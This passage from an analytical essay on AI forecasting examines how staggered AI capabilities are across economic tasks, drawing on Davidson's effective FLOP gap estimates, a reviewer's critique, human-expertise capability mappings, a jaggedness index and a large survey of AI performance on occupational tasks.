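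In many jobs, the tasks depend closely on one another. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, points out that nobody wants a cook who follows most of a recipe or a drummer who is mostly on the beat, and thinks this kind of dependence is usual within a job. If that is right, averages across tasks describe single jobs badly.

But employers can hand work to AI before it matches people at every step. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a series of steps that must all succeed. In its example, a data scientist defines a question, fetches data, analyses it, drafts a report and presents the findings. If AI does the middle three steps in a row, a person needs to check only the report. Adding a step to such a chain requires no extra checking, though it makes the chain more likely to fail. A firm may therefore give AI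 a step that a person would do better, to avoid interrupting the chain.

In this model, improvements in AI may have little effect for a while and then a large effect all at once. If the reliability of each step rises from 80% to 95%, the success rate of a three-step chain rises from 51% to 86%. Once reliability is high enough to make a longer chain worthwhile, the firm reorganises several steps together.

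Demirer and colleagues found some support for this in records of how people use AI. The steps that AI carries out are next to one another more often than chance would produce. AI is also more likely to do a given kind of step in workflows where it does the neighbouring ones, which makes it less likely that AI's steps cluster only because neighbouring steps are similar. A language model supplied the order of steps in the occupational data, but the results were similar for business processes that practitioners had put in order themselves.

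Economists disagree about how much weak links matter for the economy as a whole. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Jones and Tonetti assume an elasticity of substitution between tasks of less than 1. They predict that faster growth due to automation will make US output only 4% higher by 2040, and 19% higher by 2060, than it would otherwise have been. Machines improve rapidly at the tasks they can do, but the tasks that still need people limit overall growth. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the gap between economists' and AI researchers' forecasts to this assumption about elasticity.

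Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) replies that Jones assumes a fixed set of necessary tasks, an elasticity of 0.2 and automation of about 2% of tasks a year. The essay attributes the disagreement to different views of how general-purpose AI will be. The five-task example supports this, because if all five ranges coincided, every exponent in the table would give the same crossing, 1.6 OOMs from 10% to 90%. The elasticity matters only if AI masters some tasks well before others, so disputes about weak links are largely about how staggered the tasks are.

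A single elasticity may also be the wrong tool. *Comment on Barnett 2025*, an essay about replacing office workers with AI, argues that economists estimate elasticities from small historical changes and can't safely apply them to a thousandfold increase in remote labour. Firms may easily replace some on-site work with remote work at first, then find they can't do without the on-site tasks that remain. Similarly, workarounds for AI's poor memory cope with small gaps but fail with large ones. A forecaster could allow for this by setting the domain score to zero until every task is above some minimum level, then using an average.

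### Choosing a rule for the question

The right rule depends on what someone wants AI to do, so measuring AI systems alone can't determine it. *On Jaggedness* (Coey, 2026) distinguishes cases where one success is enough from cases where one failure can be catastrophic. A single correct proof settles a mathematical problem, and the number of failed attempts doesn't matter if checking them takes little effort. The best-task rule suits research of this kind. In the five-task example, it puts the crossing between 24 and 26, ending ten months before the weakest-task crossing begins.

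The best-task rule also applies to some dangers. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks, since breaking one link can ruin a whole chain. Someone with an AI that is superhuman only at software engineering might be able to hack the financial system. Other dangers need several skills. Morris and colleagues note that planning a biological attack would take reasoning, coding and specialist knowledge. The weakest of these skills then matters most, and the AI's weaknesses elsewhere are irrelevant.

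An average is best when the tasks are separate and their value adds up, as when a newspaper buys proofreading, summaries and interviews from different suppliers. A task's score needs a cap only if quality beyond some point adds no value. Proofreading needs one because a page with no errors can't be proofread any better, but a cap on investigative stories would leave out real gains, since a better story can always win more readers. An uncapped average is still a poor guide to when AI could replace a reporter, because even a very valuable surplus in one task doesn't make up for a missing interview.

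When one failure spoils the whole and AI works alone, it is better to combine the tasks by taking their product or using the weakest one. Coey warns that this gives a late signal, because by the time AI's worst performance matches people's, its average will be far above theirs. Someone who considers it the cautious choice may be unprepared for what AI can do before then.

Most firms will combine AI with people for as long as each is better at something. Coey suggests multiplying the better of the two scores on each task:

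output = max(human₁, AI₁) × … × max(humanₙ, AIₙ)

Suppose the newspaper's own staff score 0.5 on all five tasks. Without AI, the product is 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. At 27, AI scores 1 on three tasks, 0.5 on fact-checking and 0 on interviewing, so AI alone produces nothing. If AI does the three tasks it scores 1 on and the staff do the interviewing, together they produce 0.25, eight times what the staff produce alone. This gain depends on the newspaper being able to divide the tasks this way. If fact-checking happens in the middle of an interview, the same worker has to do both. Coey expects smaller gains from jobs that are hard to divide.

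Workers can also do their remaining tasks better when AI takes over the others. In *O-Ring Automation* (2026), Gans and Goldfarb assume that workers have a fixed amount of time and spread whatever AI frees up over the tasks they still do. Their pay can rise because good work on the remaining bottlenecks is worth more when machines do everything else well. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that when a job's tasks depend on one another, forecasts that average AI's ability across those tasks overstate how many people will lose their jobs. An editor should therefore use the combined product to estimate when AI will make the newspaper more productive, and the product for AI alone to estimate when the newspaper could run without reporters.

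## Estimating the stagger for the whole economy

The examples so far used invented staggers. Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) is the most complete attempt to estimate a real one, covering all paid cognitive work. Its inputs date from about 2022, and its growth rates are now far too low. Its estimate of the stagger has held up better, although the evidence for it was always indirect.

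### The effective FLOP gap

Davidson asked how much more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks than to train AI that can do 20% of them. He called the difference the *effective FLOP gap*. Cognitive tasks include the mental part of manual jobs, such as a plumber working out why a boiler has failed and what to do about it.

Each task counts in proportion to what people earned by doing it in 2020. If someone who earns $40 an hour spends ten hours a week on email, that adds $400 a week to the weight of email. AI counts as able to do a task only if it can do it "readily", meaning that an organisation could profitably adapt its work to the AI within a year.

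The starting point of 20% is somewhat arbitrary. Davidson thought that AI might reach 5% through a few isolated successes, such as self-driving cars, and that by 50% it might already have transformed the economy. At 20%, AI could add about $10 trillion a year to world output, since output is about $100 trillion and workers receive roughly half of it.

To see what the gap measures, list all tasks in order of the effective compute at which AI can readily do them. Let c₂₀ be the base-ten logarithm of the compute at which AI can do 20% of the work, weighted by pay, and c₁₀₀ the logarithm at which it can do everything. Then:

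gap = c₁₀₀ − c₂₀

The gap therefore runs from the 20th percentile of task difficulty to the maximum. Like any measure based on the share of tasks completed, it reflects the stagger but not the widths. *Takeoff speeds report*, the long version of Davidson's study, defines tasks as the smallest subtasks of a job, so that AI either can or can't do each one.

In the reporter example, AI masters the five tasks at 26, 26.5, 27, 28 and 29 on the log-compute scale. If proofreading accounts for 10% of a reporter's pay and summarising for 20%, AI passes the 20% mark at 26.5, when it masters summarising. The gap is then 2.5 OOMs, compared with 3 OOMs if every task accounted for the same share of pay.

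Moravec's landscape, which rising computer power slowly floods, illustrates this. Each piece of land is a task, its area is the pay for that task, and its height is the effective compute AI needs to do it. The gap is how far the water must rise between covering a fifth of the land and covering the last peak. A low plain with one tall mountain has a large gap, even if the mountain covers very little of the map. The gap is small for a high plateau, because the water takes a long time to reach it but then needs to rise only slightly more to cover it all.

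### Davidson's evidence

Nobody could measure the gap directly in 2023. Davidson thought AI could readily automate less than 1% of cognitive work at the time, so it had not yet reached even the 20% mark. He therefore relied on several indirect comparisons.

Some of them only put an upper limit on the gap. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson's median guess is that training AI to do every cognitive task would take 10³⁶ operations with 2020 methods. The largest training run by July 2022 had used about 3 × 10²⁴, so the gap could be no more than 12 OOMs. He also doubted that a run 300 times as large would produce AI able to do 20% of tasks, which lowered the limit to nine. The limit depends heavily on the endpoint. If 10³⁰ operations were enough for every task, his best guess for the gap would be only two or three OOMs.

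The most direct evidence comes from comparing different tasks. In Finnveden's extrapolations for language models, the models pass 90% on the first benchmark about four or five OOMs before they do on the last. Davidson reduced this to three, mainly because developers had since learned to train models with less compute. He then added two OOMs, for a best guess of five, because researchers choose benchmarks that are neither trivial nor hopeless for current models, whereas the tasks in an economy vary much more.

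Different tasks may also need different kinds of training. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which played the video game StarCraft, took about 2 × 10²³ operations to train. OpenAI's language model GPT-1 was similar in size but took only 10¹⁹. If some jobs need AI trained like AlphaStar and others need AI trained like GPT-1, this difference alone could put their positions more than four OOMs apart.

Davidson also looked at how much AI improves within one kind of work as compute grows. GPT-3 used about 300 times as much effective compute as GPT-2, or 2.5 OOMs. He guessed that AI able to do a fifth of all language tasks would need about two more improvements like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3 to do them all, which would take five OOMs, or four with more efficient training. In Go, an intermediate amateur is about 2,800 Elo points below the best player in the world. Each doubling of AlphaGo's training compute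 added 300 to 700 points, so closing that gap would take four to nine doublings, or one to three OOMs.

An estimate based on brain size gives a smaller gap. Like Greenblatt, Davidson used the finding that people with larger brains score slightly higher on IQ tests. He estimated that a 10% increase in size adds about 4.5 points. A tenfold increase is 24 such steps, which would add about 110 points, enough to go from an IQ of 45 to 155. If a model ten times as large also needs ten times as much training data, crossing that range takes two OOMs of compute.

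A much larger figure comes from *horizon length*, which is roughly how long a model has to work before its developers can tell whether a change has improved it. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost immediately, while one that learns to run a project might wait a month. Lengthening the horizon from ten seconds to a month, a factor of about 260,000, could add more than five OOMs. Davidson gave this argument little weight because he wasn't sure that horizon length was a useful concept.

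Finally, it may be hard to automate only part of a job. Someone who gives a presentation has to research, plan, write, check and deliver it. AI that can write a talk only from a carefully formatted plan saves little time if someone has to prepare that plan. Davidson illustrates the effect with an economy of 100 small tasks, in which each job needs 90 of them and employers can't use AI in a job until it can do 80 of the 90. If AI learns the tasks in random order, employers can't automate any of a typical job until AI can do about 89 of the 100. Most jobs then go from no automation to full automation while AI learns the last 11. This effect makes the gap smaller, though Davidson didn't estimate by how much.

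The table shows how he weighed the evidence, apart from the two upper limits.

| Evidence | Best guess for the gap | Weight (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between domains | 5 OOMs | 4 |
| Progress within one domain | 5 OOMs | 3 |
| Brain size among people | 2 to 3 OOMs | 3 |
| Brain size among animals | 3 OOMs | 2 |
| Horizon length | over 5 OOMs | 2 |
| Difficulty of partial automation | smaller | 4 |

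The weighted average of the first five rows is 4.2 OOMs, counting "over 5" as 5 and "2 to 3" as 2.5. Davidson settled on about four and considered anything from one to eight plausible. In his summary, he groups the evidence more coarsely, giving about five OOMs for the growth of capability with training compute and about two for brain size.

If the tasks' positions follow a bell curve, a forecaster can convert this gap into a standard deviation, s. The 20th percentile is 0.84s below the average. If "all tasks" means 99% of them, the endpoint is 2.33s above the average and the gap is 3.17s. If it means all 18,838 task statements in the US occupational database, the endpoint is about 4.0s above the average and the gap is about 4.8s. A gap of four OOMs therefore implies an s of 0.8 to 1.3 OOMs, so the one OOM assumed in the earlier tables was reasonable.

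### The reviewer's objections

An unsigned critique, *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, argues that Davidson's reasoning about the gap contains conceptual mistakes. Its author is probably David Schneider-Joseph, since the critique recommends framing the question with Moravec's landscape and the *Takeoff speeds report* thanks him for that point.

The reviewer objects to using progress within any single domain. Go can overstate the gap because only the very best players earn a living from the game, so most of the improvement from amateur to champion has no economic value. It can also understate the gap because it leaves out all the work that is harder for AI than Go.

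The formula for the gap supports this objection, because an economy with narrower human ranges can have a larger gap. If an economy has ten equally paid tasks whose ranges are each four OOMs wide and all coincide, AI masters all ten at the same moment and the gap is zero. If the ranges are instead half an OOM wide and spaced half an OOM apart, AI masters the second task, and so reaches 20%, four OOMs before it masters the tenth.

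Davidson's comparison of GPT-2 and GPT-3 holds up better than his comparison with Go because language models do thousands of tasks, so the distance between doing a fifth of language tasks and doing all of them already includes stagger. But he estimated that distance by intuition. Dropping all the evidence from within domains lowers the weighted average only from 4.2 to 4.0 OOMs.

A bigger problem is that Davidson averaged figures that were actually lower bounds. If one measurement shows that a wall is at least two metres high and another shows at least five, the wall is at least five metres high, and the average of three and a half is too low. The reviewer would therefore take roughly the largest of the lower bounds. That puts the gap at five OOMs or more, if the estimates from horizon length or from differences between domains are sound.

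But the largest of several uncertain estimates tends to be too high. Suppose five methods estimate a lower bound whose true value is three OOMs, and their errors are independent with a standard deviation of 1.5 OOMs. The highest of the five estimates will be 4.7 OOMs on average. Taking the largest bound is a good rule only when each bound is reliable, and several of Davidson's are little more than guesses.

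The reviewer also separates two kinds of difficulty, which can be plotted on a chart. The horizontal axis is the lowest IQ a person needs for a task, and the vertical axis is how much harder the task is for machines than for people. Automation begins in the bottom left corner and ends in the top right. Brain size is relevant only to the horizontal distance, so the reviewer treats the estimate based on it as a lower bound, possibly a very loose one.

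The chart can be turned into a sum. Let h be the part of a task's position that comes from its difficulty for people, and m the part that comes from its extra difficulty for machines, both in OOMs:

position = h + m

If h varies by two OOMs and m by four, and some tasks are highest on both while others are lowest on both, the positions are spread over six OOMs. But there may be no such tasks. Moravec thought that the tasks people find hardest, such as long calculations, often suit machines best. In the extreme case, m falls by one OOM whenever h rises by one, so every task has the same position and the gap is zero. The horizontal distance is therefore a lower bound only if the two kinds of difficulty don't largely cancel out, and nobody has measured how much they do.

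The reviewer thought Davidson should give much more weight to differences between domains, because those are the differences the gap is meant to measure. This is the most convincing part of the critique, and it makes five OOMs a better central estimate than four. The true figure could be much higher. The extra compute needed to train AI like AlphaStar may come on top of the differences among language tasks. The hardest AlphaStar-like task could then need over eight OOMs more compute than the easiest language task, though this matters only if people earn money from both.

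### Chimpanzees and people

The case for a small gap rests partly on a comparison with chimpanzees. A human brain has about three times as many neurons as a chimpanzee's, and Davidson allowed another factor of three for better "software". People can do office work that chimpanzees can't, so perhaps a tenfold increase in effective brain power is enough to cross the whole gap.

This corresponds to one or two orders of magnitude of training compute. If a model ten times as large needs ten times as much data, training it takes 100 times as much compute. If training compute instead grows with the computation a brain does while learning, it rises only about tenfold, because people and chimpanzees learn for about the same length of time.

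The reviewer found some support for the first version. Species with more neurons in the cortex take longer to reach a given stage in understanding that hidden objects still exist. Cats take two weeks, great apes other than humans take five months and people take eight months. Larger brains may therefore learn from more experience. But the reviewer knew of no such pattern among people. Without one, Davidson's estimate based on human brain size would fall from two OOMs to one.

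The more important reply is that AI has a different design from primate brains and can become useful in many domains long before it overtakes people in all of them. Primate brains are similar in design to one another, so the reviewer would expect an enlarged one to overtake people at nearly everything over roughly a twofold increase in size. Davidson made a similar point himself, noting that a pocket calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers, which someone with an IQ of 45 can't do in their head. The comparison with chimpanzees leaves out stagger, which the gap is supposed to measure.

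The reviewer acknowledged that the reply isn't conclusive. People run more slowly than cheetahs but invented cars, so a great strength in one area can make up for a weakness in another. Similarly, AI that was far better than people at programming might write tools for tasks it couldn't do directly. It would then reach the last peaks in Moravec's landscape sooner.

The estimate also depends on the choice of animal. A rat's brain is about 100 times smaller than a person's. Davidson thought it possible that rats could do 20% of cognitive tasks if evolution had selected them for it, which would make the gap four to six OOMs. He found the comparison with chimpanzees more plausible. Both comparisons start from a guess, because neither animal actually does a fifth of the world's cognitive work.

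### From OOMs to years

To convert the gap into years, Davidson first considered only human investment, ignoring help from AI. He estimated that the effective compute of the largest training run would grow by 0.7 OOMs a year at first and by 0.4 later. At an average of about 0.5 OOMs a year, crossing the four-OOM gap would take eight years.

He then used a computer simulation, the Full Takeoff Model, which tracks spending, chips, algorithms and the share of work that AI can do. Extra bottlenecks raised the estimate to 12 years, and letting AI contribute to research and the wider economy cut it to five.

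Davidson was unsure of nearly every input, so he also ran the model 10,000 times with randomly chosen values. The median time was three years, and the middle 80% of results ran from 0.8 to 12.5 years. One reason for the shorter median is that he rejected combinations in which AI could already do more than 1% of the economy's tasks. A large gap combined with an easy endpoint puts the early tasks within reach of existing systems, so rejecting these combinations removed many large gaps and lowered the median gap from 4 OOMs to 3.3. Another reason is that AI research might be easier to automate than other work.

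His slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, simplify all this to one division. The table includes the slides' three cases, and its last two rows use the growth rate of 1.2 OOMs a year from earlier examples.

| Calculation | Gap | Growth per year | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human investment only | 4 OOMs | about 0.5 OOMs | 8 years |
| Full model, best-guess inputs | 4 OOMs | varies | 5 years |
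| Full model, median of 10,000 runs | 3.3 OOMs | varies | 3 years |
| Slides, aggressive | 1 OOM | 2 OOMs | 0.5 years |
| Slides, median | 3.5 OOMs | 1.3 OOMs | 3 years |
| Slides, conservative | 8 OOMs | 0.5 OOMs | 16 years |
| Davidson's gap at 1.2 OOMs a year | 4 OOMs | 1.2 OOMs | 3.3 years |
| Larger gap at 1.2 OOMs a year | 5 OOMs | 1.2 OOMs | 4.2 years |

These times run from the 20% mark to the end, so they leave out the width of the tasks' human ranges. A forecaster has to add that width to estimate the time from when AI enters the human range on a fifth of the work to when it reaches the top of the range on all of it. If every range is two OOMs wide, a gap of five OOMs becomes a total of seven, which takes 5.8 years at 1.2 OOMs a year.

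### Why growth can't stay constant over a long span

A single task with a width of two OOMs takes 20 months to cross, and growth may not change much in that time. Over five or seven OOMs, a constant rate is much less believable. The forecaster should divide the span into stretches and add up the times:

time = d₁/g₁ + d₂/g₂ + …

Here d is the length of a stretch in OOMs, and g is the growth rate along it in OOMs a year.

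In Davidson's example for human investment, effective compute initially grows by 0.7 OOMs a year. Developers get 0.3 of that by using a larger share of the world's AI chips for one training run. That share can rise by only one more OOM, which takes 3.3 years, and effective compute grows by 2.3 OOMs in that time. Growth then slows to 0.4 OOMs a year, so the remaining 1.7 OOMs take 4.2 years. The total is 7.5 years, close to Davidson's figure of eight.

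To find the total time, add up the years AI spends on each stretch. Two OOMs at 0.5 OOMs a year and two more at 2 OOMs a year take 4 + 1 = 5 years. Averaging the growth rates of equally long stretches underestimates the total, because AI spends more time on the slow ones. In this example, the average rate is 1.25 OOMs a year, which would give only 3.2 years for the four OOMs.

Growth in training compute can slow as money and chips run out. The *Takeoff speeds report* assumes that a single training run could use at most about 10% of the world's computing power. In 2022 the share could still grow by three or four orders of magnitude before reaching that limit, but Davidson expected only one or two to remain by 2030.

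Growth can also speed up, especially if AI does more of the research that improves AI. In Davidson's simulations, a decade before AI can automate all cognitive tasks, software quality typically doubles every 2.9 years and the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every 3.1 years, which together add 0.2 OOMs a year. One year before full automation, the doubling times are 0.2 and 0.3 years, which add 2.5 OOMs a year. One OOM of stagger could then separate two late tasks by less than five months, but two early tasks by years.

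The reviewer suggested that acceleration could also come from the transformer's advantage over older networks, which grows with scale. If that pattern continued, the same improvement would be worth about 150 times more at 10³⁶ operations than at 10²⁴, or an extra 2.2 OOMs. The reviewer also thought that new techniques, such as having an AI reason step by step, might bring full automation much sooner than Davidson's model could represent. But the reviewer thought that if the model's approach was right, Davidson may have underestimated the gap, and the crossing could take longer than he predicted.

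The gap and the growth rate also affect each other. If the compute needed for the hardest task stays the same, a larger gap means AI can do the easier tasks sooner, and so can start helping with research sooner. Davidson's model then predicts that the crossing takes longer but ends earlier.

### What has changed since 2023

Forecasters have since revised the growth rate much more than the gap. In 2025, one of them updated Davidson's model with Epoch AI's estimate that effective compute was growing about 12-fold a year, instead of the original 2.5-fold or so. The forecaster also lowered the estimate of the compute needed for full automation from 10³⁶ operations to about 2 × 10³². With both changes, the predicted date of full automation moved from about 2040 to about 2030.

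The update kept the gap of four OOMs between 20% and 100% but does not independently support it. It set the new endpoint by estimating how much work the AI systems of late 2024 could do and then adding the distances taken from the 2023 model. If the true gap were six OOMs, the same method would have placed the endpoint two OOMs too low.

Davidson's dates and growth rates are therefore best read as what seemed reasonable before the recent growth in AI. His range for the gap, from one to eight OOMs, still describes the uncertainty fairly well. At 1.2 OOMs a year, crossing the gap would take between 10 months and 6.7 years.

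## Checking the estimate against measured capability profiles

The estimates so far rely on human ranges inferred from exam percentiles, scaling curves and guesses about the whole economy. A more direct check is to put people and AI systems on the same scale and see when AI passed each group of people.

### Human groups on a capability scale

General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's 2026 paper *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* placed groups of people on the capability scale that Ho and colleagues built. The lab entered each group into the database as if it were an AI model, using human scores that other researchers had published for the same benchmarks. It then fitted a straight line to the capability of the leading AI models over time and noted when the line reached each group's level.

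| Group | Capability | Date AI reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Average human (mostly online crowd workers) | 0.55 | December 2022 |
| Skilled generalist (advanced education in another field) | 1.54 | February 2024 |
| Domain expert (PhD level in the field) | 2.54 | May 2025 |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | no date given |
| Top performer | 4.53 | October 2027 (projected) |

AI took 29 months to get from the average human to the domain expert. The top performer is as far above the expert as the expert is above the average human, so at the same rate AI would take another 29 months to reach the top performer, or 4.8 years for the whole crossing.

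The lab gives a 95% interval of May 2027 to March 2028 for the last date, but this leaves out uncertainty about how good the top performers are. Their level is estimated from two scores. A top player scored 90% on GeoBench, a test of working out where a photograph was taken, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90% on a set of hard mathematics problems. Most of the other groups have only two to four scores each.

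The projection already looks too late. Epoch AI now publishes its capability scores in different units, with Gemini 2.5 Pro at 146.2 and GPT-5 at 150.0. These models score 2.54 and 2.81 on the lab's scale, so one point on that scale equals about 14 of Epoch AI's, which puts the top performer at about 174 in Epoch AI's units. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's newsletter that month. If the conversion is right, AI reached the top performer's level 11 months earlier than projected, and the whole crossing took 3.9 years.

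The conversion is rough because the two models are so close together. If one point equaled 18 of Epoch AI's points instead of 14, the top performer would score 181. At the recent pace of about 14 points a year, AI would reach that score in the spring of 2027, which is still at the early end of the lab's interval.

The lab's dates also suggest that effective compute for these tasks grew faster than the 1.2 OOMs a year used here. At Ho and colleagues' rate of 0.39 points per OOM, the distance from average human to domain expert is 5.1 OOMs. Crossing it would take 4.3 years at 1.2 OOMs a year, but AI crossed it in 2.4. The lab recalculated the scale after removing some benchmarks, which may have stretched it. Another likely reason for the difference is that the remaining benchmarks are mainly technical, and training models to reason has helped most with mathematics and science.

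### Why the scale leaves out much of the stagger

The lab removed 8 of the 38 benchmarks because they are easy for people and hard for AI. They include ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles on which crowd workers score 77%, and VPCT, a visual test on which three volunteers got everything right. When the lab included them, average humans ranked above both skilled generalists and domain experts.

For example, suppose there are only two tests, a science exam and a set of visual puzzles. AI matches the average person on the exam at a capability of 0.5 and the expert at 2.5. Average people and experts do about equally well on the puzzles, and AI matches both at 4. If researchers give average people only the puzzles and experts only the exam, AI will appear to need a capability of 4 to match average people but only 2.5 to match experts.

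Missing data explains part of the odd result. To test this, the lab assumed that generalists and experts would score 100% wherever average people scored above 90%. Most expert groups then moved above average people, although average people still ranked higher than they should.

More complete data would correct the order of the groups, but the puzzles would still be above the exam. In the example, AI needs to gain two points to go from the average person's level to the expert's on the exam, which takes 29 months at the lab's pace. Going from the average person's level on the exam to the expert's level on the puzzles takes 3.5 points, or 51 months. Without the puzzles, the crossing would therefore be 22 months shorter.

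The filter is reasonable for measuring technical skill, and the lab says its results apply only to that. But tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI have human ranges high on the compute scale, and they often determine when AI finishes crossing the human range in a domain. The lab's figure of 3.9 to 4.8 years is therefore a crossing time for technical test questions, and is closer to a lower bound for general competence.

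### The jaggedness index

Morris and colleagues propose a way to measure unevenness directly. It uses the scores described earlier, in standard deviations from the human average and capped at a limit C, such as 3. Before the cap, a model's score on task i is:

zᵢ = (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ

Here xᵢ is the model's raw score, μᵢ is the average human score and σᵢ is its standard deviation. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the capped values across N tasks:

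J = √[(1/N) · Σ(zᵢ − z̄)²]

Here z̄ is the average of the capped values. J is 0 if the model is equally far above or below people on every task, and it can't exceed C.

Their example uses the AIME, a 15-question school mathematics competition, and the first version of ARC-AGI. The human average on the AIME is 6.24, with a standard deviation of 3.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2, so its z-score is (13.2 − 6.24)/3.5 = 1.99.

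| Model | Mathematics | Visual reasoning | Average | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +2.29 | +0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

With two tasks, the index is half the distance between them. The index fell because visual reasoning improved by 1.49 standard deviations and mathematics by only 0.30.

Part of that fall may come from the tests' maximum scores. A perfect score on the AIME is 2.50 standard deviations above the human average, so Gemini 2.5 Pro had little room left to improve. A perfect score on the puzzles is only 1.57 standard deviations above average. A model that got full marks on both would have an index of 0.47, even if it were far more skilled at mathematics than at puzzles.

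The cap has the same effect on a larger scale. Suppose a model starts two standard deviations above people on one task and one below them on another, and gains 1.44 standard deviations a year on both (1.2 per OOM times 1.2 OOMs a year).

| Year | Stronger task | Weaker task | Index without a cap | Index with a cap of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | −1.00 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 3.44 | 0.44 | 1.50 | 1.28 |
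| 2 | 4.88 | 1.88 | 1.50 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 6.32 | 3.32 | 1.50 | 0 |

The capped index reaches zero once the AI's performance on both tasks is more than three standard deviations above the human average, even though the gap between the two stays the same. The same happens with any number of tasks.

Morris and colleagues use the cap because a model can be so far above people on one task that it would otherwise dominate the index. The cap doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether AI is still within the human range on some tasks. But a falling index is not evidence that the stagger is shrinking. To test that, a forecaster needs uncapped scores on tests where a model can score higher than the best people.

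### Crashing waves and rising tides

The largest measurement of AI on ordinary work comes from the research group MIT FutureTech. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked whether AI masters a narrow set of tasks suddenly (a crashing wave) or improves gradually at everything (a rising tide).

They used GPT-4 to pick out tasks in the US occupational database on which a language model could save at least 10% of the time. For 6,648 of these tasks they wrote 12,078 concrete examples, and had five models from a pool of 41 attempt each example. People with experience of the work then rated the answers from 1 to 9, giving more than 60,000 ratings in total. A 7 meant that a manager could use the answer without edits, an 8 meant that it was as good as an average worker's, and a 9 meant that it was better than an average worker's.

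Across all models, 60% of answers scored at least a 7, 49.7% at least an 8, and 27% a 9. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the share of usable answers that leading models gave on tasks that take people an hour and a half rose from 60% to over 70%. If that pace continues, models will succeed 88% to 97% of the time on most of the tasks by 2030.

The argument for a tide rests on how success falls with the length of the task. Mertens and colleagues measure success in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Their model is:

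log-odds of success = α + δR − β · log₁₀T

Here R is the model's release date in years, T is the time a person needs for the task, and α is a constant. The estimated β is 0.27, so making a task ten times as long lowers a 60% success rate by 6.6 percentage points. In METR's data, which mostly covers software and research engineering, β is 1.08, and the same increase in length lowers the rate by 26 points.

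The formula also gives the stagger between tasks and the length of the crossing. The published figures imply that δ is about 0.36 a year. If one task takes people ten times as long as another, AI reaches the same success rate on it β/δ later, or nine months. Going from 10% success to 90% is a change of 4.4 in log-odds, which takes 4.4/δ, or about 12 years. The stagger is therefore 6% of the crossing time. With METR's β it would be 25%, whatever the value of δ.

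Mertens and colleagues tried several explanations for why their results differ from METR's. Removing METR's shortest tasks lowered METR's slope only slightly, from 1.08 to 0.99. Errors in workers' estimates of task length would flatten the curve, but the typical estimate would have to be off by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole gap. The most likely explanation is that the work differs, since a memo can be good enough in many ways, unlike a program, which either runs or doesn't.

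The three quality levels allow a rough estimate of how long AI takes to cross part of the human range. The reported trend for leading models implies that the log-odds of a 9 rise by about 0.47 a year. At that rate, the share of 9s would take about three years to rise from 27% to 60%, which is the current share of usable answers. So AI takes roughly three years to get from work that barely passes to work that beats an average employee's, compared with the 20 months assumed here for a range of two OOMs. Both levels fall inside the human range, so crossing all of it would take longer.

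The survey, like the lab's scale, leaves out many of the tasks AI is worst at. Every prompt contained all the information needed, answers were limited to 700 words, and no task required opening files, using software or talking to people over several rounds. Mertens told Murray, in *How will AI automation hit*, that the success rates don't mean a corresponding share of tasks "can or should be automated today".

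### Two patterns that produce the same curve

A smooth rise in the average percentile across thousands of tasks doesn't show that AI improves smoothly at each of them. The formula for the average percentile gave a span of 2.56 · √(h² + s²), where h is the SD of human skill on each task and s is the SD of the tasks' positions, both in OOMs. Only the sum of the squares matters, so a large h with no stagger can give the same span, and the same curve at every point, as a small h with a lot of stagger.

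| | Wide ranges, all at the same position | Narrow ranges, staggered |
|---|---|---|
| h | 1.5 OOMs | 0.5 OOMs |
| s | 0 OOMs | 1.41 OOMs |
| Time for the average percentile to go from 10 to 90 | 3.2 years | 3.2 years |
| Time for a single task to go from 10 to 90 | 3.2 years | 1.1 years |
| Tasks on which AI beats 90% of people, halfway through | none | 33% |
| Tasks on which AI beats fewer than 10% of people, halfway through | none | 33% |

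The average looks the same in both domains, but workers can tell them apart. In the domain with wide ranges, everyone has about three years to adapt. In the domain with narrow ranges, a worker whose task comes early has about one year, while one whose task comes late notices no change until much later.

Mertens and colleagues' results are compatible with both patterns. The researchers found that success depends little on a task's length, which rules out a wave that moves steadily from short tasks to long ones. But the average would still look like a tide if small waves reached tasks in an order unrelated to length. They also found only moderate differences between types of work, with success rates from 49.8% for legal tasks to 69.0% for installation, maintenance and repair. At the measured pace, that gap equals a little over two years of progress. Each type of work contains many tasks, though,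 so its average can hide waves among them.

To tell the patterns apart, researchers need to give the same questions to a series of models and let each model try every question several times. The crossings are narrow if each model gets most questions either right every time or wrong every time, and the next model always gets many of the missed questions right. They are wide if success on each question rises gradually from one model to the next, such as from 30% to 40% to 50%. Human scores on the same questions would show where in the human range each change happens.

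Results for whole benchmarks are a partial substitute. Epoch AI fits a separate curve to each benchmark. A steep curve suggests a narrow crossing, but a shallow one could come from either pattern, since the benchmark may mix easy and hard questions.

AI performance on some tasks rises very steeply. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released about six months later, scored 88%. Over the same period, AI's performance on office work was rising by several percentage points a year.

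### How uneven AI was in late 2026

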